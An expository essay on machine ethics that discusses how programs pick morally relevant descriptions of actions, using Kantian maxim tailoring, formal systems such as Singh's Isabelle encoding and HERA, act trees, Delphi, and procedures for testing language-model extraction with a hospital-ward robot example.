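People often want to know why one verdict holds and not another. Ciabattoni and colleagues explain this with a pair of facts, one that is true and one that would have led to the other verdict. In their example, simplified from Austrian traffic law, vehicles longer than 12 metres may not drive unless they exceed the limit by at most 500 millimetres because of aerodynamic devices. If an inspector stops a 12.3-metre vehicle without such a device, the explanation includes both its length and the missing device. In the ward, the explanation is that the robot must leave the door unlocked because Ms Adler has not agreed, but could have locked it if she had. A nurse who hears this knows she can ask Ms Adler.

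## Choosing which descriptions are morally relevant

Every action has countless true descriptions, and a program can apply moral rules only to the ones that someone has defined. The ontology for the hospital ward has a term for Ms Adler's agreement but none for the day of the week, the colour of the door or the robot's serial number. It would be just as true to say that the robot locked a green door, or that it locked a door on a Tuesday. The modeller, not the action model or the reasoner, chose to leave these facts out because they seem to have nothing to do with right and wrong, and few people would disagree with her about the door's colour.

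Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with Immanuel Kant, whose moral test attracts programmers because it seems to need no list of forbidden action types. The test applies to a *maxim*, the principle on which someone acts, often written as "in context C, do A for purpose P". Kant's Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on maxims that they could at the same time will as a law for everyone. Borrowing money with a false promise to repay it fails the test because, if everyone short of cash did this, lenders would stop lending and the promise would no longer bring in money.

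In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Anscombe objected that Kant's test is useless without a rule about which descriptions of an action a maxim may use. Kant was very strict about lying, and she thought it had never occurred to him that a lie could be relevantly described as anything but a lie.

### One lie and three maxims

Suppose a man called John Doe is hiding his friend Sara from Bill, who wants to murder her. On a Tuesday, Bill knocks on the door and asks where she is, without saying why. Doe tells him that she has gone out, so that Bill will go away. The result of Kant's test depends on how we describe this lie:

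| Maxim | What would happen if everyone acted on it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I will lie when I want someone to believe something false | People would stop believing each other, so lies would deceive nobody | Fails |
| I will lie to a murderer to protect his victim | Murderers might stop believing the answers and search the house anyway | Disputed |
| I will lie on Tuesdays if my name is John Doe | A few people would lie on one day a week, and everyone else would go on trusting what they hear | Passes |

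Christine Korsgaard defends the lie to the murderer by arguing that he would believe it even if everyone lied to murderers. A murderer can't announce his plans, so he has to suppose that the person at the door doesn't know who he is. If he did announce them, she thinks the right response would be to refuse to answer. Her defense makes the result depend on what murderers believe, which is at least a sensible thing to argue about.

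The Tuesday maxim is a bigger problem, because it would also pass if Doe were lying to cheat Sara out of her savings. Anyone can make a lie pass the test by adding enough detail to the maxim, which philosophers call *tailoring*.

A bad description can also make a harmless act fail a moral test. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses a man who marries another man to share his life with him. Some critics of Kant worry that the man's maxim fails if it includes only the act of a man marrying a man, since sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians often reply that the man is marrying because he loves his partner, and that the maxim "When I love a man, I will marry him" passes.

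### What the agent actually intends

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill answered Anscombe in *Acting on Principle* by arguing that the agent's actual intention determines the maxim. Doe would have told the same lie on a Wednesday or under another name, so these details are not part of his maxim, even though they are true of his lie.

This deals well with excuses that people invent afterwards. It also suggests a way to find idle details by changing them and seeing whether the agent would still act. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, imagines a household robot that neglects the dishes. The robot explains that its joints are starting to rust and its mechanic has advised it to avoid water until it gets a rustproof coating. If the robot still left the dishes after getting the coating, the rust couldn't have been its whole reason.

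But people can have strange intentions. Suppose Doe's astrologer has told him that the stars protect liars called John Doe on Tuesdays, and he really does lie for money only on that day. His maxim then includes his name and the day, and it passes the test, but his lies are no more acceptable. O'Neill's answer rules out tailoring only when it is insincere. This matters for robots because a robot really does act on the condition "if it is Tuesday" when a programmer writes it into the code.

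The agent's own description can also leave out what matters most. In Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), a woman called Karli murders a rival candidate for a job. She also destroys a collection of cells, and a maxim about destroying cells might pass. O'Neill could reply that Karli must intend to kill her rival because she needs her permanently out of the way. That seems right, but the tests for intention did not show so clearly whether the death in the footbridge case was intended.

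### Dropping the idle conditions

Hooker and Kim make the agent's reasons part of what they test. They write an *action plan* as C ⇒ A, where C is the set of conditions that the agent takes to justify action A. The conditions must together be enough for the agent to act, and each must be necessary. Hooker notes that an action plan is what Kant calls a maxim.

To prevent tailoring, Hooker and Kim require the plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. If C ⇒ A is an action plan and C′ is a stricter set of conditions (C′ implies C, but C doesn't imply C′), then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

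Their example is an ambulance driver who is stuck in heavy traffic and about to be late for an appointment with his boss. There is no medical emergency, but he turns on the siren and lights. He would have done the same if engine trouble had made him late to collect his children from day care. His plan therefore shouldn't mention the boss or the traffic. For driver *a*, it contains:

- C₁(a): it is really important for *a* to be on time.
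- C₂(a): *a* will be late without the siren and lights.
- C₃(a): *a* can get away with using them when there is no medical emergency.
- A(a): *a* uses the siren and lights.

Writing C(a) for all three conditions together, Hooker and Kim's *generalisation principle* accepts the plan only if

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x))).

P means something is physically possible, and ◇ means the agent can rationally believe it. So the driver must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt his plan while his own conditions still held and he still acted on them.

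If all ambulance drivers used their sirens whenever they were in a hurry for something important, the city would crack down and monitor them. C₃(a) would then be false, so the plan fails. A plan that mentioned only appointments with the boss in heavy traffic would pass, because these are so rare that the driver could still expect to get away with it. The verdict therefore depends on the rule that plans must be as general as possible.

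The same rule removes Doe's name and the Tuesday from his plan if he would have lied without them. It doesn't remove them in the astrologer case, because there Doe treats both details as necessary. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) accept in *Taking Principles Seriously* that an agent's reasons may not convince other people, as long as they are coherent enough to explain the choice.

It would also be hard for a program to apply the rule by itself. "I am late for an appointment with my boss" doesn't logically imply "it is really important to be on time", so someone has to supply the information that connects them. Hooker and Kim concede that people must identify the most general plan, but they regard it as a judgement about facts. That is plausible for a human driver, who either would or wouldn't have used the siren to collect his children. But the programmer of a driverless ambulance writes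 its plan rather than discovering it.

Kim and colleagues separate the ethical part of the test from the factual part. Their example is a thief who takes a watch from an open display. They describe the watch as "an item" because the thief would steal anything he wanted if he could get away with it. The generalisation principle produces a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true for the theft to be ethical. It would be true only if the thief could rationally believe that he would still get away with stealing if everyone in his position stole. One could check this by asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

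This division of labour is useful, but the choice of description comes before both parts. If the researchers asked shop owners about thefts by people called John Doe, the owners might truthfully say they wouldn't change anything. More data of this kind wouldn't show that the researchers had asked the wrong question.

### Kant's test in a theorem prover

Singh, following O'Neill, represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G) of context, act and goal. Someone *wills* the maxim if she does A whenever C holds. The maxim is *effective* for her if G comes about exactly when she wills it. A maxim is prohibited if it would not be effective once everyone willed it.

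These definitions follow Korsgaard's test of whether a purpose could still be achieved if everyone acted on the maxim. On a different interpretation of Kant, a maxim fails only if it would be impossible for everyone to act on it. That rules out false promises, which depend on a practice of promising, but not killing, which stays possible however many people do it. Korsgaard's test does rule out, for example, the maxim of a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep, because if all mothers acted on it, her own mother could have killed her as a baby.

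Singh used about 100 lines of code to add the rule to an existing logic of obligation in Isabelle, a program that helps users construct and check proofs. In doing so, Singh discovered that the context must not already contain the act or the goal, a condition Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. The system becomes inconsistent if the rule covers maxims that break this condition, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast."

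With suitable definitions, Isabelle proved three results:

- Lying is prohibited. A lie here means knowingly saying something false for a goal that requires someone to believe it. The proof assumes that if everyone said a particular false thing, nobody would believe it.
- Joking is permissible. The joker also knowingly says something false, but the goal doesn't require anyone to believe it.
- Lying to the murderer at the door is permissible.

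The contrast between lies and jokes shows why it helps to include the goal, since the same false sentence could be either. The result about the murderer is less informative. Singh wrote Korsgaard's assumptions about the murderer's beliefs into the problem, but according to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use them. The proof also leaves out the assumption about trust that the ban on lying depends on. That ban covers lies in any context, so with the assumption added, it would apparently cover lying to the murderer too. The verdicts seem to differ because Singh included different background facts each time, not because the context includes a murderer.

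Singh also tested the system, the plain logic of obligation and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation for eight properties that a Kantian system should have. Singh's system had all eight, Kroy's had two and the plain logic had none. None of these properties concerns tailoring. Singh acknowledges that "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes Kant's test but should be prohibited, and leaves it to future work to determine which circumstances are morally relevant.

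Olson tries to prevent tailoring by leaving context out of the maxim. A maxim in this system has only an act and a purpose, and the program replaces the names in it with variables. Suppose Karli falsely promises Jan to repay a loan so that she has money to travel. The program turns this into a law that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to someone. It would replace John Doe's name in the same way.

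But some of the context matters. Olson contrasts a murderer who cuts someone with a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life, and attributes the different verdicts to their purposes. The patient's willingness is neither an act nor a purpose, though, so to keep it the modeller has to include it in the name of the act, as in "cut a willing patient". Another modeller could then tailor a description in the same way, by naming an act "lie on a Tuesday".

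The purpose needs careful wording too. In Olson's proof against murdering the other candidate, Karli wants to be hired and to possess the job *securely*. If everyone with this purpose killed their rivals, someone would kill Karli, so her plan would fail. This contradiction wouldn't arise if she were acting out of revenge and didn't care whether she survived. Olson's system takes the maxim as given. Olson reports that philosophers, including O'Neill, have argued that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement.

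### Counting only what affects people

Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids people to treat anyone merely as a means and requires them always to treat a person as an end as well. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned it into a test for their HERA software. Their models list the people in a situation, the goals of each action, and which actions and consequences affect which people, positively or negatively. The definitions are as follows:

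- An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively.
- On a narrow reading, it treats her as a means if the action, or something it causes, affects her and helps to bring about a goal.
- On a broad reading, it treats her as a means if any direct consequence of the action affects her.

An action is permissible if it also treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. In the lever case, the death of the man on the side track doesn't help to save the five. On the narrow reading of "means", the bystander therefore doesn't treat him as a means and may pull the lever. On the broad reading, she does treat him as a means, and none of her goals benefits him, so she must not pull it. Lindner and Bentzen let the modeller choose which reading to use.

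The test has some unusual results. It permits a man to have his leg amputated to save his life, because the goal benefits the person who suffers the harm. But it forbids Bob to give Alice flowers if he does so only because Celia will enjoy seeing Alice happy. Nobody is worse off, but Alice's happiness isn't one of Bob's goals. If the modeller adds it to his goals, the gift becomes permissible. Lindner and Bentzen admit that this is demanding, since a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals, and someone who defends herself against a murderer must even have a goal such as keeping him out of jail.

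This approach offers an appealing answer to Anscombe by treating a detail as irrelevant if it affects nobody. The modeller can then leave out the day of the week without appealing to a universal law, but still has to decide what counts as affecting someone. If being deceived affects Bill, Doe's lie is impermissible unless one of Doe's goals benefits Bill. If it doesn't, the lie is permissible, at least on the narrow reading. People who disagree about the lie could reasonably disagree about whether being deceived affects Bill.

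Lindner and Bentzen describe a case that their test can't handle. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thought that people have a duty to develop their talents, but Bob isn't using anyone by being lazy. Lindner and Bentzen had already added a principle to account for duties to help others, which selects a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. That principle doesn't favor art over laziness, because both benefit Bob. They could tip the choice towards art by adding an audience who would enjoy his paintings, but Kant regarded this as a duty to oneself, so the program would reach his verdict for the wrong reason. "Wasting a talent" may be a morally relevant description even though it doesn't describe an effect on anyone, and the model has no way to represent it.

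### Whether anyone could write the list

All of these systems need a list of relevant features or a rule for finding them. Moral *particularists*, such as the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, think that no fixed list exists. In one of Dancy's examples, borrowing a book from someone normally gives you a reason to return it to him, but not if he had stolen it from a library. Similarly, Ms Adler's agreement normally counts in favour of locking the door, but if she agreed only because the robot frightens her, it may count for nothing, or even count against locking it. A programmer can add a condition about fear, but a particularist expects endless further exceptions.

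Kim and colleagues reply briefly that particularists accept that people use rules in moral reasoning, and that a rule-based ethics doesn't have to treat every case alike. Both points seem right, but they don't show that anyone could finish the list of exceptions.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a more precise way to state the disagreement. They represent a moral theory with two components. A *relevance function*, N, selects the properties that matter in each context K. A *weighing relation*, ⊵, ranks sets of these properties. If N(x, K) is the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K, then

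x is permissible in K if N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y.

In the lever case, suppose that only killing someone and rescuing someone matter. Pulling the lever has both properties and waiting has neither, so pulling is permissible only if {kills, rescues} ranks at least as high as the empty set. The shadow of the bystander's arm is not a relevant property, so it does not affect the ranking. Two people who disagree about pulling the lever may agree about which properties matter (N) but disagree about how to rank sets of them (⊵), which is the question that vetoes and weights address. Anscombe and Kant disagree about which properties belong in N.

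Some relevant properties depend on what else the agent could do. In an example that Dietrich and List take from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest doesn't take the biggest piece of cake. She may take the medium piece of three, but not if the biggest is already gone, because taking the medium piece would then fall under the description "taking the biggest piece". Lindner's record of an action doesn't list the alternatives, so a program would have to get them from the action model before it could recognise this action type.

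This framework can accommodate much of what particularists believe. N can select different properties in different contexts, provided that the contexts differ in some way. The weighing relation also compares whole sets, so a property can improve one set and make another worse. But particularists deny that anyone could write N down as a finite rule, which a programmer has to do.

However, the framework doesn't specify which properties are morally relevant. Dietrich and List show that if any property is admissible, their method can represent every possible pattern of verdicts, for example by using properties like "being option x in context K", which explain nothing. They suggest excluding such properties by placing reasonable constraints on what is admissible. Those constraints would presumably also exclude "a lie told by John Doe", but deciding which constraints are reasonable raises Anscombe's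 problem of choosing the relevant descriptions again.

### What a designer can do

A designer can avoid much of the tailoring by fixing the vocabulary before looking at the cases. If she writes the definitions while looking at a case whose verdict she already knows, she can always find some detail that produces that verdict. Ideally, one group would write the definitions and another the cases. The designer could also ban names, dates and serial numbers from the definitions unless someone can explain why they matter.

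New cases will still reveal omissions, and each time she should add a general type, such as "agreed out of fear", and run all the old cases again. It would help to count how often this happens. If a hospital's hundredth case is as likely to need a new type as its tenth was, the particularists are probably right about hospitals, and the robot should refer more decisions to people.

The designer should also check whether the verdicts survive added detail. In the ward, she could start from a record in which Ms Adler hasn't agreed to the locked door, change one thing at a time and compare the results:

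| Change to the record | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| The door is green | No |
| Another patient with the same condition and wishes is in the ward | No |
| It is Tuesday | No |
| Ms Adler has agreed to the locked door | Yes, if the rules allow confinement with consent |
| The building is on fire | Yes, if the robot was going to lock the door |

Changes that should affect the verdict are as important to the test as changes that should not, because a program that forbade every action would pass a test that varied only irrelevant details. The test is especially useful for checking exceptions and weights. For example, a careless exception for green doors could cancel the rule against confinement even though the action was still labelled Confine. A program that gets its descriptions from a language model needs a similar test for changes in wording.

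Different theories can reach all the same verdicts for different reasons, as Dietrich and List emphasise, so checking that the verdicts are correct isn't enough. Suppose a robot locks the door only when a certain nurse is on duty, and this nurse always asks the patients first. The robot's verdicts will seem to depend on consent until the nurse forgets to ask. The designer should inspect the reasons the program outputs, and test a case in which the nurse is on duty and nobody has agreed.

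Someone still has to decide which details belong in each row of the table. This is easier than listing everything that matters, since people who disagree about lying to murderers can agree that the colour of the door is irrelevant. They may sometimes be wrong about what is irrelevant. If Ms Adler has agreed to a locked door only on Tuesdays, the day of the week matters, but only because of her agreement. The modeller should then record that she has agreed to the locked door tonight and leave Tuesday out of the definition.

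## Obtaining descriptions from text and checking them against human judgement

Lindner's record of the pull and the invented record of Ms Adler's locked door both needed a person to write down the facts in a form that a reasoner can use, which is slow work. Aijaz and colleagues needed an applied ethicist to outline the classes of their ontology, and again to model one case about a painkiller. A robot on a ward would meet new situations every day, often through a spoken request or a nurse's note. A language model could turn such text into records, but someone would have to check them.

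The obvious standard for checking a description is how people divide up the action themselves. Consistency isn't enough, because an ontology can be consistent and still classify the ringing of a bell as a rescue.

### Act trees

The American legal scholar John Mikhail thinks that people analyse an action before they judge it, much as they analyse the grammar of a sentence before they understand it. He represents the analysis as an *act tree*, which he adapted from Goldman's trees of generated acts. Each node describes what the agent did. The main line runs from the agent's first movement, through the means, to her goal. Effects she doesn't need to reach that goal go on side branches.

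Here are simplified trees for the two trolley cases:

| Place in the tree | Lever | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the main line | She pulls the lever | She pushes the big man |
| Means | She turns the trolley onto the side track | She puts him in the trolley's path |
| Further means | She keeps the trolley away from the five | She makes the trolley hit him, which stops it |
| End | She saves the five | She saves the five |
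| Side branch | Turning the trolley makes it hit the man, which kills him | Making the trolley hit him kills him |

Both trees contain a collision with a man, but it is part of the main line only in the footbridge tree. *Moral dilemmas in females* reports that adults tend to call the push impermissible and are more willing to permit pulling the lever. Mikhail explains such verdicts with the doctrine of double effect and a legal rule against intentional battery, which is roughly hitting or touching people without their consent. The person who pushes commits battery as a means, while the bystander at the lever causes a collision only as a side effect.

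The trees fit those verdicts, but a theorist who already knows the verdicts could draw trees to fit them. In *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018) therefore looked for evidence other than moral verdicts. They used linguistic probes, which are questions about language whose answers depend on how people structure the action. As an illustration, if people see the lever case as the tree depicts it, "she saved the five by turning the trolley" should sound right to them and "she saved the five by killing the man" should sound wrong.

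Levine and her colleagues ran six studies. In the first, they tested a pair of hypothetical trees for two classic dilemmas. The answers supported the trees, apart from some unexpected results, which they tried to explain in the next three studies. In the fifth, they applied the method to a less familiar case to show that new experiments can settle a dispute about how people represent an action. In the last, they argued that their method captures people's representations better than an alternative.

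Programmers can use probes to test an ontology's output without anyone having to agree about right and wrong. If the program lists the man's death as a means in the lever case and people reject the matching "by" sentence, the program has structured the action differently than its users do.

This assumes that people first build the tree and then judge it. In *Action trees and moral judgment*, Knobe reports experiments that seem to show that people's moral judgements also change the tree. His best-known experiment, from 2003, suggests how this could happen. The chairman of a company starts a new programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. In a second version, his motive is the same but he knows that the programme will help the environment. Of the people who read the first version, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who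 read the second said that he helped it intentionally.

The chairman's goal, knowledge and indifference are the same in both stories, so a program that fills in Lindner's record would treat the harm and the help alike, and its judgement would differ from most people's in one of the stories. Whether this is a fault depends on the program's purpose. A program that has to predict how people talk should copy the asymmetry, but one that supplies facts to a moral rule probably shouldn't, because the disapproval would count twice, once in the label "intentional" and again in the rule.

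### From a story to a record

*Moral dilemmas in females* prints short versions of both trolley cases, with an empty boxcar as the trolley. They show what a language model would have to do. The table sorts the entries for a record of the push in the footbridge version:

| Part of the record | What the story states | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Given name | Push the man | Nothing |
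| inContext | The boxcar is about to hit the five | The man has not agreed to be pushed |
| causes | The man is dead; the five are safe | The boxcar stops because it hits him |
| forReasons | Nothing | The agent would push in order to save the five |

The inferences matter more than the stated facts. The story leaves out why the five are safe once the man is on the track. Unless the record includes the fact that his body stops the boxcar, no test for means can find that the agent uses him, and pushing him looks the same as pulling the lever. The lever version includes the equivalent fact, that the lever sends the boxcar down another track.

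Most language models would fill this gap correctly because the trolley problem is common in their training data. That makes it a poor test, since a model may reproduce the standard analysis and still make mistakes on a note about a ward door. Tests should use unpublished stories instead.

The story only offers an option, which two people could take for different reasons, so a careful extractor would leave the entry for the reason empty or record "to save the five" as a guess. One way to do this is to have the model copy the words that support each entry, and mark the entry "inferred" or "not stated" if no words support it. The reasoner can then treat an unstated agreement as unknown, which matters for the definition of Confine.

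A machine can also ask for context that a description leaves out. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2023) built *ClarifyDelphi*, a system that generates questions about actions whose moral status depends on missing context. If someone reports lying to a friend, a useful question is why, because a lie that protects the friend's life may be acceptable. They trained the system to prefer questions whose possible answers would lead to different judgements. A ward robot could use the same principle and first ask whether Ms Adler has agreed to the locked door, because the answer could change the judgement.

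In *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2023), Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine used a language model to extract morally relevant features from a story and a separate, more formal cognitive model to predict people's moral judgments from those features. They tested this combination on stories about breaking a rule, such as the one against cutting in line, and reported accuracy 18 percentage points above the previous best. Users can also see which features a prediction is based on.

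Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) made more use of logic in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. A language model writes an explanation of why an action violates a moral principle, and an external solver tries to prove the conclusion from it. If the proof fails, the language model tries to add what is missing. The solver also identifies steps that the proof doesn't need.

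A solver can detect gaps in an argument but not false premises. If the language model misreads a nurse's note and records that Ms Adler agreed, the reasoner will validly infer AgreedConfinement from a false premise. If a model fills in each of the record's four parts correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole record right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The labels may be right more often than that, since Kill, for example, depends only on the effects, so a mistake about the reason doesn't change it. It makes sense to measure accuracy separately for each entry and to worry most about the entries where a mistake would change a label.

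Few evaluations do anything like this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's judgements match people's in curated scenarios. The writer of a curated scenario has already picked out the facts that matter, which is much of what the extractor is supposed to do. Such evaluations may therefore overstate the models' competence. Some models that outperform ordinary people on standard vignettes do worse than people when the relevant facts are hidden among irrelevant ones, as they are likely to be in a nurse's notes.

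### Delphi and judgement without a record

The alternative is to skip the record and train a model to go straight from a description to a verdict. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released on 14 October 2021 with a website where anyone could try it. Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, context could change its answers in sensible ways. It classed ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, even "during workdays", but as justifiable for someone in a meeting.

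Nobody had to define Ignore or list the exceptions for meetings, which is a big advantage over an ontology, and Delphi could judge almost any action that someone could type. But its mistakes are harder to diagnose. Its developers reported that it struggled with acts that might be illegal. For example, being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light, though an emergency might. A hurry and an emergency both give the driver a reason to be quick, and a program with separate entries for context and reason could at least show which danger, if any, it had found. With Delphi, a user could only try more phrases and see how the answers changed.

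Social media users began posting Delphi's answers almost as soon as it appeared, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). The paper reports a more systematic test, using standard questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral views. Delphi's answers were somewhat inconsistent, but on the whole they resembled the views of the demographic groups that had supplied the training judgements. This is to be expected of a system that learns by imitation, and it means that a figure like 90% measures agreement with particular people.

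In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi as a system for predicting the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledge its limited cultural awareness and its biases. They also explore a hybrid that combines the learned judgements with explicit moral constraints. Some of Delphi's developers have therefore moved part of the way towards the programs with rules, while Kwon and his colleagues moved from rules towards language models.

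Delphi's group also studied context directly in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023). Rao, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to find contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, and to explain why. Setting a fire at a campsite, for instance, is more acceptable than setting one in a dry forest. They started with a small amount of material from GPT-3, then repeatedly trained smaller models on their own output, using a filter based on human judgements to remove bad examples. This produced 1.2 million contexts and explanations for about 115,000 actions. Human raters approved of between 85.9% and 99.8% of them, depending on what they were rating.

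A modeller could use this collection to find conditions that are missing from an ontology. If the definition of an action type ignores something that makes hundreds of similar actions worse, it probably needs review. But the collection doesn't specify which part of the record each context changes. "Setting a fire to keep warm" adds a reason, "setting a fire in a dry forest" adds a circumstance, and "setting a fire that burns down a house" adds an effect. A person or another model would have to sort the contexts into these categories.

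### When only the words change

A change of context may justify a different verdict, but a change of wording that leaves the facts the same shouldn't. Wording often changes verdicts anyway, in people as well as machines. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a set of dilemmas for use in experiments, discusses earlier research which found that people are more inclined to do nothing when a dilemma uses "kill" and more inclined to act when it emphasises "save". These are ordinary words for the two types that Lindner's program assigns to the pull, so showing a human supervisor only one of the labels could push them towards a verdict.

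The dilemmas in that set avoid the problem. Both words appear in the paragraph that describes the proposed action and its results, so every participant learns that someone will die and others will live. The final question uses neither word, asking instead whether it is appropriate to *throw* an injured person out of an overloaded aircraft in order to *keep* everyone else in the air. Because the reader already has the facts, replacing "kill" with "throw" removes no information. In a one-sentence story without that paragraph, the same replacement would hide a death, and a different verdict would be reasonable.

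This suggests testing whether a rewording is harmless by comparing the correct records of the two versions. If the records are the same, the verdicts should be too. Adding "during a meeting" to a description of ignoring a call changes the record, because it gives a new fact about the context. Replacing "ignoring" with "failing to pick up" does not. A phrase like "imprisoned Ms Adler" is harder to classify, because it reports that she couldn't leave but also implies that the robot did wrong. The record should include that she couldn't leave, and should leave out the implied wrongdoing unless the text gives a fact to support it.

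Language models are sensitive to changes in wording that most people would consider trivial. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier studies in which models had chosen between two outcomes. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings about the models' moral preferences didn't hold up.

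*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports a more worrying pattern. The first study compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. A second study, with 474 participants, reproduced this and found that most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A third study, with 491 participants, found the same tendencies in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

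Suppose that a model is biased toward "no" and gives that answer 70% of the time, both when a user asks whether the bystander should pull the lever and when the user asks whether she should leave it alone. The model then recommends pulling the lever in 30% of its answers to the first question and 70% of its answers to the second. The facts are the same in both cases, so this difference is an error.

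The preference for inaction is harder to assess, because in the usual trolley cases it can't be separated from respect for a moral rule. *Beyond Trolleyology* points out that following the rule against killing normally means doing nothing, while saving the most lives means acting. It describes a variant of the footbridge that reverses this. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley, and his body will stop it and save the five. You could grab his arm and save him, but then the five would die. Asking two opposite questions about each case separates several tendencies that might otherwise look the same:

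| Tendency | Push the man? | Refrain from pushing him? | Grab the falling man? | Let him fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "no" | No | No | No | No |
| Always do nothing | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Save the most lives | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Never sacrifice the one | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The four answers in the second row could come from someone who always does nothing, or from someone with the respectable moral view that one may never kill a person to save others but may let a person die if that saves more. The table therefore can't show that a model in this row is biased. It would help to add a case in which the agent can stop the trolley with a signal that harms nobody. Someone with the moral view would send the signal, while someone who simply prefers inaction would not.

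People show a similar preference. According to *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, they think directly causing harm is worse than passively allowing it, and see actions as more blameworthy than inactions. The old dispute about killing and letting die is over whether this is a bias or a moral insight. Turning an act into an omission therefore changes a program's record, even if the outcomes stay the same, so a pair of stories that differ in this way shouldn't go into a test of harmless rewording.

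In their last study, Cheung and her colleagues compared models with and without the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the figures may well be out of date. Testing a new model on the same pairs of questions takes little effort, and a designer would be unwise to assume that greater capability has removed the biases.

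### A checking procedure

The checks below are for a system in which a language model fills in the record and a reasoner assigns the types. They start from a story for which a person has written the correct record by hand. For the ward, this could be the starting case, in which the robot locks the door without Ms Adler's agreement, to protect her, and so prevents a fall.

The tester first checks whether paraphrasing the story changes the record, which it should not. The tester writes several versions in different words or a different style, and a second person confirms that none of them adds or removes a fact. Because a language model can give different answers to the same text, the tester should also run the original several times. If the record changes in 4% of the repeated runs and in 5% of the paraphrases, the wording makes little difference. If it changes in 30% of the paraphrases, the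 wording is affecting the record.

Next come *minimal pairs*, two stories that differ in a single fact. Using the definitions of Protect and AgreedConfinement from the earlier ward example, and the cautious definition of Confine as making someone unable to leave, the expected results are:

| Change to the story | Expected change in the record | Expected change in the types |
|---|---|---|
| The robot "turned the key in the door" | None | None |
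| Ms Adler had agreed to the locked door | Context | AgreedConfinement is added |
| The story doesn't mention whether she agreed | Her agreement becomes "not stated" | None, but the program should ask |
| She slept all night | Effects | Protect disappears |
| The robot locked the door only to keep thieves out | Reason | Protect disappears |

The tester should compare the records as well as the types. In the last two rows the label Protect disappears for different reasons, and a system that deleted the wrong entry would still pass a test that compared only labels. The row about the missing agreement is probably the most valuable, because a language model may fill the gap with what is usual in hospital stories.

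The third check is to compare the inferred types with labels from people who did not write the definitions and who have read the story, not the record. Given Knobe's results, it also seems wise to ask one group which words describe the action and another group whether it was permissible. This avoids prompting the first group for a moral judgement, but it won't remove the influence of moral judgement on the labels, since people may judge the robot without being asked to.

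Raw agreement can mislead when a type is rare. Suppose people apply the word "confine" to 10 actions out of 100. A program that never infers Confine agrees with them about the other 90, which sounds impressive for a program that has missed every case. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate one would expect by chance, given how often each side uses the label. Here both are 0.9, so κ is 0. The tester should also report misses and false alarms separately, because failing to notice a confinement is usually worse than asking a nurse about a harmless locked door.

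People won't always agree with each other, and that shouldn't count against the program. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), two philosophers and a computer scientist classified 48 ethical machines by the moral theory behind them. After discussing their disagreements over several rounds, they still couldn't agree about four of the papers, so they labelled those "Ambiguous". If specialists can't always agree on the label for a published system, ordinary readers will surely disagree about whether some locked doors are confinement. The tester can keep such cases in a separate group, where the right output for the program may be to report that the label is disputed.

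When the program and a clear majority of people disagree, the tester can find the fault by checking one stage at a time. She first replaces the language model's record of the story with one that a person wrote by hand. If the reasoner now gives the correct label, the language model's record was wrong. If the label is still wrong, she checks the list of caused effects against the action model, since a different causal test might have produced a different list. If the effects are right, the definition is probably at fault, and she can ask the people who chose the other label what they noticed in the story that the definition leaves out.
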